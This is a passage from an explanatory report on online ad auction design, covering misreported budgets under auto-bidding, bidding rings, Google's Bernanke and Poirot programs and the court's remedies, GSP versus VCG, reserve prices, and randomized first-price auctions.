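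Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, prove that advertisers who truly want to maximize value within their limits cannot gain by misreporting budgets or targets when everyone uses a single multiplier in first-price auctions. Reporting a stricter limit never wins them more value, and reporting a looser one makes them violate their true limit. But an advertiser can get around the single multiplier by splitting its campaign into several with different limits, which gives it some of the finer control that can make first-price markets less efficient.

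If the software can choose a separate bid for each impression, first-price rules no longer guarantee that advertisers report honestly. Alimohammadi and colleagues study two advertisers, A and B, in a market of many tiny ad opportunities. In equilibrium, A wins the opportunities where the ratio of its value to B's exceeds a threshold. A tighter limit on A can sometimes shift that threshold in A's favor, because it also changes B's costs. In this model, first-price and second-price auctions give the same allocation and payments, so advertisers can gain from misreporting under both.

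Their second-price example shows how a smaller budget can win more. A has a budget of 20 and B has a budget of 49.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's value | 2.1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| B's value | 1 | 20 | 25 | 100 |

If A reports its true budget, then in one stable outcome A bids 0.7 times its values and B bids 0.91 times its own. A wins the first two items but can't afford the third. If A reports a budget of 10, the software can settle on multipliers of 1 for A and 0.217 for B. A's higher bids raise the total B would pay for items 3 and 4 to 50, just over B's budget. B has to give up item 3, and its low multiplier makes every item cheap for A.

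| | A reports 20 | A reports 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Items A wins | 1 and 2 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| A's value and payment | 42.1 for 19.1 | 72.1 for 10 |
| B's value and payment | 125 for 35 | 100 for 20 |
| Seller's revenue | 54.1 | 30 |
| Total value | 167.1 | 172.1 |

The false report cuts revenue by 45% but slightly improves the allocation, because A values item 3 more than B does. A's gain isn't certain, however, because with these numbers each report allows more than one stable outcome. A could also win the first three items after reporting its true budget, or only item 1 after reporting 10.

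Alimohammadi and colleagues find that two advertisers have no incentive to misreport when their values are strongly aligned, so that both compete hard for every impression. They also cite a 2023 result by Feng and others that welfare in first-price auctions is at least a quarter of the best achievable level when advertisers choose their reported budgets strategically. This theoretical limit allows for large losses but does not estimate how much welfare is lost to false budgets.

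### Coordinated bidding

The Q-learning simulations showed that bids can stay low without any agreement, but competitors can also agree to take turns winning. In bid rotation, the members of a ring decide whose turn it is, and the others stay out or submit bids meant to lose. McAfee and McMillan (1992) showed in *Bidding Rings* that when members cannot pay one another, they can often do no better than to all bid the minimum and have the winner chosen at random. Taking turns has the same effect on average.

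Suppose two bidders' values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the reserve price is zero.

| Average per auction | First-price equilibrium | Bid rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Both bidders' profit | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Seller's revenue | 0.33 | 0 |
| Total value | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The seller loses 0.33, but the ring gains only 0.17. The rest is lost because the members take turns winning regardless of who values the item more. A quarter of the value can be lost while prices stay perfectly steady, so there may be no volatility to reveal the ring. If the members could pay each other, they could give each item to the one that valued it most and lose no value.

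Bidding rings are harder to sustain in first-price auctions than in second-price auctions. In a first-price auction, the member chosen to win bids almost nothing, so another member can take the item by bidding slightly more. In a second-price auction, the chosen member can safely bid its full value, and a member who cheats has to pay that full value to win.

Frequent auctions weaken this defense. A member with a value of 0.9 that cheats once gains about 0.9. If the ring then breaks up, the cheat loses about 0.08 per auction compared with continued rotation. These losses outweigh the gain after 11 auctions, which software may play in a fraction of a second. The punishment depends on members noticing the cheating, and feedback on the minimum bid to win would make that easier.

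Competitors that hire the same agency can have it coordinate their bids without forming a ring themselves. Suppose A values a slot at 10, B at 8 and an outsider at 5. If they bid separately, A wins and pays about 8. A shared agency can keep B out and win the slot for A at just above 5. The seller loses about 3, but the slot still goes to the bidder who values it most.

In a first-price auction, the agency has to lower A's bid to get this saving, so it can lose the slot by underestimating the outsider's bid. If the agency bids 5.10 and the outsider bids 5.50, the outsider wins, though it may value the slot at little more than half of A's 10. Under second-price rules, the agency could keep A's bid at 10 and avoid this risk.

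*From Mad Men to Maths Men* (Decarolis and Rovigatti, 2021) provides field evidence from nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions. It uses mergers among advertising agencies to separate the effect of concentration from other changes, and estimates that the average merger-driven increase in concentration cut the platform's revenue by about 11%. The study does not measure misallocation, and Google's search auctions were based on second-price rules, so the effect in first-price auctions could differ.

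### Manipulation by intermediaries and sellers

An intermediary that also runs the auction can change bids after advertisers submit them. The main evidence comes from lawsuits over Google's display advertising business. Google owns DFP, the software that publishers use to manage their ad space, and AdX, an exchange where they sell it. It also runs two buying tools, Google Ads (called AdWords in the court documents) and DV360, which serves larger advertisers.

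In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema of the federal district court for eastern Virginia found that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for ad exchanges and publisher ad servers. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) describes the main findings as an unlawful tie between Google's exchange (AdX) and its ad server (DFP), and a series of policies that favored Google in auctions. The court rejected a claim that Google had also monopolized a market for advertisers' buying networks.

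Google's Last Look policy let AdX see the best offer from rival exchanges before its own auction closed. Suppose a buyer on a rival exchange values an impression at 8 and shades its bid to 5. An AdX buyer who values it at 6 can then win by paying just over 5, and the rival exchange's buyer can't raise its bid in response. The impression goes to a buyer who values it a quarter less, and the publisher gets just over 5 even though both buyers valued it at 6 or more. Google dropped Last Look when it moved AdX to first-price auctions in 2019.

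#### Project Bernanke

Google started Project Bernanke in 2013, when AdX used second-price rules. In their complaints, the Justice Department and a group of states led by Texas allege that Google Ads lowered the second-highest bid from its own advertisers in some auctions, so the publisher received less while the winning advertiser paid as before. Google Ads used the difference to raise its advertisers' bids in auctions they would otherwise have lost. Google has acknowledged the program but disputes that it was anticompetitive.

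A simplified example with four auctions shows the effect. In the first, two Google Ads advertisers bid 10 and 8, and an outside buyer bids 5. In each of the other three, one Google Ads advertiser bids 6 and an outside buyer bids 7. Everyone bids their value, and fees are left out.

With the program, Google Ads removes the bid of 8 from the first auction. The publisher receives 5, the advertiser still pays 8, and the remaining 3 goes into a pool. In each of the other auctions, Google Ads raises its advertiser's bid above 7. The publisher receives 7, with 6 from the advertiser and 1 from the pool.

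| Total over four auctions | Without the program | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers' revenue | 26 | 26 |
| Google Ads advertisers' profit | 2 | 2 |
| Outside buyers' profit | 3 | 0 |
| Total value | 31 | 28 |
| Sales through Google Ads | 1 | 4 |

In this example, the wrong bidder wins three of the four auctions and nearly 10% of the value is lost, but average prices don't change. Google earns fees on more sales, and outside buyers lose. If each auction belongs to a different publisher, the first publisher loses 3 and each of the others gains 1. The example shows how the alleged method could cause misallocation but doesn't measure how much it actually caused.

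In a first-price auction, an intermediary can't reduce the publisher's revenue by lowering the second bid, because only the winning bid determines that revenue. But it could still build up a similar pool by submitting less than it charges the advertiser in some auctions and more in others. First-price auctions usually have the advantage that the winner can check its own payment, but it can do this only if it knows what bid reached the exchange.

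#### Project Poirot

Project Poirot, which began in 2017, lowered DV360's bids on exchanges that Google judged not to be running true second-price auctions. Google described this as protecting advertisers from overpaying. The Justice Department argued that it also shifted spending from rival exchanges to AdX.

The same bid cut can have both effects. The earlier bid-shading example, with a value of $6 in a quiet first-price market, shows the difficulty.

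| Bid on the rival exchange | Advertiser's expected profit | Expected spending on that exchange |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0.85 | $4.25 |
| $3 | $1.80 | $1.80 |
| $2 | $1.40 | $0.70 |

Cutting the bid from $5 to $3 more than doubles the advertiser's profit, even though the exchange loses over half its revenue. Cutting it further to $2 lowers both. A fall in spending on rival exchanges is therefore not enough to show that Google was favoring itself. Checking whether the software cut bids below the advertiser's most profitable level is a more useful test, and it requires data on the chance of winning at each bid.

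#### The court's remedies

On 2 September 2026, Judge Brinkema rejected the Justice Department's requests to make Google sell AdX and publish the code for DFP's final auction. The two-page order accepted most of the proposed rules on Google's conduct and gave the parties 30 days to submit a joint draft of the final judgment (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). The full opinion became public later that month.

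The Department of Justice (2026) said that the remedies restrict bidding that favors Google's own products, and that Google had committed to stop discriminatory bidding by AdWords. Google also agreed to disclose more about how its auctions work. It must connect AdX and DFP to Prebid, an open-source system that lets publishers collect bids from several exchanges. These measures address the kind of steering the plaintiffs complained about, but outsiders will have less to check than if the auction code were public.

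Montoya points out that DV360, the tool Poirot ran on, is exempt from the orders on data sharing and interoperability. AdWords may still favor AdX and DFP if an advertiser's return-on-investment instructions call for it. To enforce that rule, the court-appointed monitor would have to distinguish good bidding from self-preference, the same problem Poirot raises. The remedies will last six years.

The litigation continues, and the department was still considering its options in mid-September. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that publishers have asked a federal judge in New York not to let Google pause a related trial, arguing that Google's appeal in the Virginia case would not disrupt the trial.

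## Auction rules meant to reduce instability and misallocation

Bidders in first-price auctions keep revising their bids partly because a winner can save money by bidding less. Search engines addressed this in 2002 by charging each winner the next-highest bid instead of its own. Other proposals keep the first-price rule but limit how often bids can change, set a minimum price, or choose the winner partly at random when bids are close.

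### Charging the next-highest bid

In a generalized second-price (GSP) auction, each advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser one place below. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2005) gives an example with two slots that get 200 and 100 clicks an hour. A click is worth $10 to advertiser A, $4 to B and $2 to C.

A and B would start a bid cycle just above C's $2 under first-price rules. If all three bid their values under GSP, none gains by changing its bid.

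Under VCG, A instead pays for what its presence costs the others. B moves down a slot and loses 100 clicks worth $4 each, and C misses out on 100 clicks worth $2 each in the second slot, so A pays $600 an hour.

| | Clicks per hour | GSP payment | VCG payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | $800 | $600 |
| B | 100 | $200 | $200 |
| C | 0 | $0 | $0 |

For the same bids, GSP never charges an advertiser less than VCG. But only VCG guarantees that bidding one's value is a best strategy. If the second slot got 199 clicks an hour instead of 100, A would earn $1,200 an hour under GSP by bidding its value of $10. By bidding $3, it would get the second slot, pay C's bid of $2 per click, and earn $1,592. *Simulation-Based Game Theoretic Analysis of Keyword Auctions with Low-Dimensional Bidding Strategies* (2012) found that equilibrium bids under GSP were well below value, so GSP doesn't end bid shading.

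Edelman and colleagues looked for bids that could last even though an advertiser can raise the price of the slot above at no cost to itself. They call an equilibrium locally envy-free if no advertiser would rather have the slot just above at the price its current holder pays. In the original example, if nobody bids more than a click is worth to them, C bids $2 and B bids between $3 and $4 in such an equilibrium. If B bid only $2.50, it would rather have A's slot at that price, so it could safely raise its bid to make A pay more.

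At the bottom of this range, payments equal those under VCG. Edelman and colleagues prove that this holds in general, so the seller earns at least as much in any locally envy-free equilibrium as it would under VCG. The highest-value advertisers also get the best slots.

Other GSP equilibria can misallocate clicks. Suppose the slots get 100 and 77.7 clicks, and A bids $2.30, B bids $4 and C bids $2. A earns $621.60 in the second slot and would earn only $600 by outbidding B. B and C can't gain by changing only their own bids either, so this is an equilibrium, but it loses about 10% of the achievable value. These bids are not locally envy-free. A could raise its bid to $3.99 without paying more, and B would then give up the top slot.

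VCG would remove the need for this maneuvering, but in 2005 Google and Yahoo! still used GSP. Edelman and colleagues suggest that VCG was hard to explain to advertisers and risky to introduce. Bidders who were used to shading their bids might be slow to stop, and revenue would fall in the meantime.

### When simple bid updates settle under GSP

Cary, Das and colleagues (2007), in *Greedy Bidding Strategies for Keyword Auctions*, studied a rule called balanced bidding that software could follow. The bidder assumes that its rivals will repeat their last bids and picks the slot that would earn it the most. It then chooses a bid b for which

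clicks in that slot × (v − price of that slot) = clicks in the next slot up × (v − b).

In the original example, B picks the second slot at $2 and solves 100 × (4 − 2) = 200 × (4 − b), which gives a bid of $3. That bid puts pressure on A, but B would be no worse off winning the top slot at that price. If every bidder follows the rule, only bids that produce VCG payments can last. Whether bidders reach those bids depends on when they update.

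| Timing of updates | Two slots | Three or more slots |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | Bids settle | Bids may cycle |
| One at a time, in a fixed order | Bids settle | Bids may cycle |
| One at a time, in random order | Bids settle | Bids settle with probability 1 |

Cary and colleagues give an example of a cycle with three slots, which get clicks in the ratio 3:2:1.

| Value per click | Bid in odd rounds | Bid in even rounds |
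|---|---|---|
| 161 | 130.50 | 145.50 |
| 160 | 130.00 | 145.25 |
| 159 | 129.50 | 144.75 |
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

In odd rounds, the top slot looks cheap, so the first three bidders all raise their bids to get it. That makes it expensive, so they lower their bids again to aim for the bottom slot. The price of the top slot alternates between 130 and 145.25, but the bids always stay in the same order as the values, and no value is lost.

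Bids settle even with simultaneous updates if each bidder considers only its current slot and those below it. In practice, updates may not be simultaneous. *On Best-Response Bidding in GSP Auctions* (Cary, Das and colleagues, 2007) notes that the system accepts an advertiser's new bid only after a random delay. *Convergence of Position Auctions under Myopic Best-Response Dynamics* (Cary, Das and colleagues, 2014) extended the convergence result to markets where clicks depend on how consumers search through the ads.

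*Best-Response Auctions* (Nisan, Schapira and colleagues, 2011) shows that bidders also have a reason to follow rules of this type, because a bidder does best to keep making the best reply to the current bids if everyone else does. These results assume fixed values and rivals who follow the rule, which may be why they are hard to reconcile with the cycles and frequent changes of leader that researchers recorded under second-price rules.

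### Limiting how often bids can change

A search engine could let advertisers update their bids only a few times a day. Edelman and Ostrovsky raised this idea but did not test it, and they doubted it would eliminate strategic bidding.

In the penny-by-penny cycle, the climb from $0.05 to about $0.60 takes some fifty bids. If two advertisers could each change their bids only four times a day, the climb would take about a week, but the average price and the lower-value advertiser's share of the clicks would stay the same. A limit on bid changes would mainly remove the advantage of speed, which can nearly double the loss of value when the lower-value advertiser is faster.

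If all bidders had to make their permitted changes at the same hour, bids could cycle in the way Cary and colleagues describe, even under GSP. Staggering the changes at random would avoid these cycles when bidders follow the balanced rule.

The drawback is that advertisers can't respond quickly when their values change. Suppose a click is worth $0.80 to a hotel and $0.60 to its rival, and the hotel leads. If the hotel's rooms nearly sell out and a click becomes worth only $0.50 to it, the slot should go to the rival. Until the hotel can change its bid, each click yields $0.50 of value instead of $0.60, a loss of one sixth.

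Edelman and Ostrovsky also warn that a limit might make collusion easier. Bids that stay in place for hours are easier for rivals to monitor. But a bidder that broke an agreement could profit for hours before the others could respond, so a limit could instead make collusion harder.

### Setting a minimum price

A reserve price sets a minimum for the bids in a cycle. The table shows the single-slot cycle, with values of $0.80 and $0.60, under different reserves.

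| Reserve price | Range of prices | Average revenue per click | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $0.05 to $0.60 | $0.325 | 12.5% |
| $0.40 | $0.40 to $0.60 | $0.50 | 12.5% |
| $0.70 | $0.70 | $0.70 | 0% |
| $0.90 | No sale | $0 | 100% |

A reserve of $0.40 makes prices steadier and raises revenue but does not improve the allocation. A reserve of $0.70 also corrects the allocation because it excludes the lower-value advertiser. With a reserve above $0.80, nobody buys.

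A seller who uses a reserve price to raise revenue without knowing the bidders' values has to accept that some items will go unsold. With two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a reserve of 0.5 raises average revenue from 0.33 to 0.42, the highest average the seller can earn. But the item goes unsold a quarter of the time, which loses 12.5% of the achievable value.

#### Reserves based on estimated values

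Advertising platforms often predict what each impression is worth to advertisers, so they can set a different reserve for each one. Deng and colleagues assume that the seller's estimate is never above the highest value and never below a fraction γ of it. They then use the estimate as the reserve in a first-price auction. If all bidders maximize value subject to return targets, the guaranteed share of achievable value is

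1/(2 − γ).

The formula is more complicated when some bidders maximize profit instead, but the results are similar.

| Lowest possible estimate, as a share of the highest value | Guarantee with value-maximizers only | Guarantee with both types |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no information) | 50% | 45.7% |
| 50% | 67% | 65% |
| 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 100% (exact) | 100% | 100% |

The reserves stop a bidder from getting one item cheaply and spending the savings on another that a rival values more. In the earlier example, A values item X at 10 and item Y at 4, while B values only Y, at 9. With reserves at 80% of the highest values, A pays at least 8 for X. The two items are worth 14 in total to A, so A can spend at most 6 on Y, and B wins Y.

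An estimate that is too high can leave the item unsold. Deng and colleagues suggest scaling all estimates down if the seller knows how far they might overshoot. For example, if estimates range from 80% to 125% of the highest value, dividing them by 1.25 gives a range of 64% to 100%. The guarantee for value-maximizers is then 74%, compared with 83% if the estimates never overshot.

The seller also needs access to information about bidders' values. Liaw, Mehta and Perlroth (2022), in *Efficiency of non-truthful auctions under auto-bidding*, note that the bidding software is often a separate system, sometimes run by another company, so the seller may receive only the bids. Accurate reserves also shift money to the seller. If the estimate of a bidder's value is exact, the winner pays at least its full value, so a profit-maximizing bidder makes no profit.

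When the seller knows the values, it can instead favor high-value bidders in the ranking. Aggarwal and colleagues describe a version of VCG that adds c times each bidder's value to its bid. For value-maximizers that each use a single multiplier, this guarantees a share of (c + 1)/(c + 2), or 90% when c is 8. Because the boost doesn't set a minimum price, it doesn't cause items to go unsold.

#### A platform that enters its own bid

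In a market where AI agents bid for prompts, a platform can set a floor by entering its own model. Trivedi and colleagues analyze a platform that announces what each prompt is worth to its model and bids exactly that amount. The guaranteed share of achievable value is then

0.63 + 0.37 × (average value of the platform's model / average highest value).

If the platform's model is worth half the average highest value, the guarantee rises from 63% to 82%. A rival agent that creates a competitive floor gives the same guarantee only if it reaches that level on every prompt, while the platform's model has to reach it only on average. If no outside agent beats the platform's bid, the platform's model answers the prompt, which would go unanswered with an ordinary reserve.

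The guarantee assumes that the platform bids honestly. A platform that both runs the auction and competes in it has a motive to favor itself, which was the central complaint in the case against Google's advertising exchange.

Trivedi and colleagues also consider excluding weak models before the auction. This prevents a very poor model from winning, but the filter may also exclude the best one. If it excluded the best model on 10% of prompts, and the best remaining model was worth 80% as much on those prompts, the filter would lose about 2% of the value. The simulated market with all 110 models lost only about 1% without a filter.

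### Leaving close contests to chance

Liaw, Mehta and Perlroth propose a randomized first-price auction for two bidders. If one bid is more than α times the other, the higher bid wins. Otherwise, the higher bid wins with probability

½ × [1 + ln(higher bid / lower bid) / ln α],

and the winner pays its own bid. If α is 2, a bid of 10 always beats a bid of 4 but beats a bid of 8 only 66% of the time.

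With the best choice of α, two value-maximizers with return targets are guaranteed at least 56% of the best possible value, compared with 50% in an ordinary first-price auction. Liaw and colleagues prove that with 20 bidders, no auction that treats them all alike and meets some mild conditions can guarantee more than about 55%. This limit falls towards 50% as more bidders join, so the advantage disappears in large markets.

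Liaw, Mehta and Zhu (2023), in *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints*, show that the 56% guarantee for two bidders still holds when they also have budgets. Randomization especially helps a bidder limited to a single multiplier. In an earlier example, an advertiser with $10 to spend faced a rival bidding $1.50 on each of ten identical impressions, so with one multiplier it would either exceed its budget or win nothing. With randomization and α at 2, it could bid about $1.70 and win almost six of the ten on average, for about $10 in total.

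Like unpredictable quality scores, randomization can stop a bid cycle. The table shows the rule, with α at 2, applied to the single-slot example, where two profit-maximizing advertisers have values of $0.80 and $0.60. Their stable bids are about $0.44 and $0.38.

| | Bid cycle | Randomized first-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Swings between $0.05 and $0.60 | $0.44 or $0.38 |
| Average revenue per click | $0.325 | $0.42 |
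| Share of clicks won by the lower-value advertiser | 50% | 40% |
| Value lost | 12.5% | 10% |

The price is much steadier and revenue is higher, but most of the misallocation remains because the rule gives the lower bidder a good chance of winning. A smaller α would decide fewer auctions at random, but small bid increases would then affect the outcome more, as they do in an ordinary first-price auction. When bidders would have bid their true values anyway, randomization only does harm. With bids of 10 and 8 and α at 2, it loses about 7% of the value on average.

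### Why many sellers keep first-price rules

Trivedi and colleagues give trust as one reason to use first-price auctions for AI agents. The winner of a second-price auction can't easily check that the second-highest bid was real, and Project Bernanke showed how a company between the buyer and the seller might change that bid. Trivedi and colleagues also point out that an agent that bids below its value makes a profit on average when it wins, even if it knows nothing about its rivals.

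Competition among sellers is another reason. Paes Leme, Sivan and Teng (2020), in *Why Do Competitive Markets Converge to First-Price Auctions?*, model ad exchanges that each choose their own auction rule. Buyers in the model use the same bidding strategy on every exchange, so they respond to the average of all the rules.

Suppose there are two exchanges of equal size and two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table shows the equilibrium bids and each exchange's average revenue per auction.

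| Exchange 1 | Exchange 2 | Bids as a share of value | Revenue of exchange 1 | Revenue of exchange 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Second-price | 100% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| First-price | Second-price | 67% | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| First-price | First-price | 50% | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The first exchange to switch from second-price to first-price auctions gains a third in revenue because buyers shade their bids less than they would if both exchanges had switched. The other exchange loses a third because it receives the same shaded bids but collects only the lower one. It then switches too, and both exchanges' revenues return to their original levels. The switch does not change the allocation, since the highest-value bidder wins throughout.

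Paes Leme and colleagues prove that exchanges also choose first-price auctions when they can set reserve prices. In the example, the two exchanges set reserves of about 0.24 and 0.32 and earn 0.39 on average, less than the 0.42 they would earn if both set a reserve of 0.5. The lower reserves leave fewer items unsold, so about 3% of the value is lost instead of 12.5%.

The model assumes that buyers do not adjust their bids to each exchange. If they did, each exchange in the example without reserves would earn 0.33 under either rule, and neither would gain by switching. Paes Leme and colleagues acknowledge that large, sophisticated buyers do adjust. This reason for using first-price auctions should therefore weaken as bid-shading software spreads, though the problem of trust remains.

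### Matching the rule to the fault

| Fault | Changes that can help | Changes that may not |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals outbid each other in small steps | Charging the next bid, randomized allocation | Limits on revision, low reserves |
| Learning algorithms settle on low bids | Reserve prices, more bidders | Charging the next bid, in some simulations |
| Bidders use savings on one item to overbid on another | Accurate reserves for each item | Charging the next bid |

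Second-price rules don't solve the problem in the last row. In the example with items X and Y, A would still get X for nothing and could still pay 9 for Y, so the market would lose the same 26% of the achievable value even with steady prices.

When Q-learning bidders with equal values keep their bids low, the seller loses revenue but the item is not misallocated. A reserve price recovers some of that revenue. Telling bidders the minimum bid that would have won can restore competition, but only with some bidding software.

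A remedy can also introduce a new kind of instability, as Ethereum's base fee does when it swings under constant demand.
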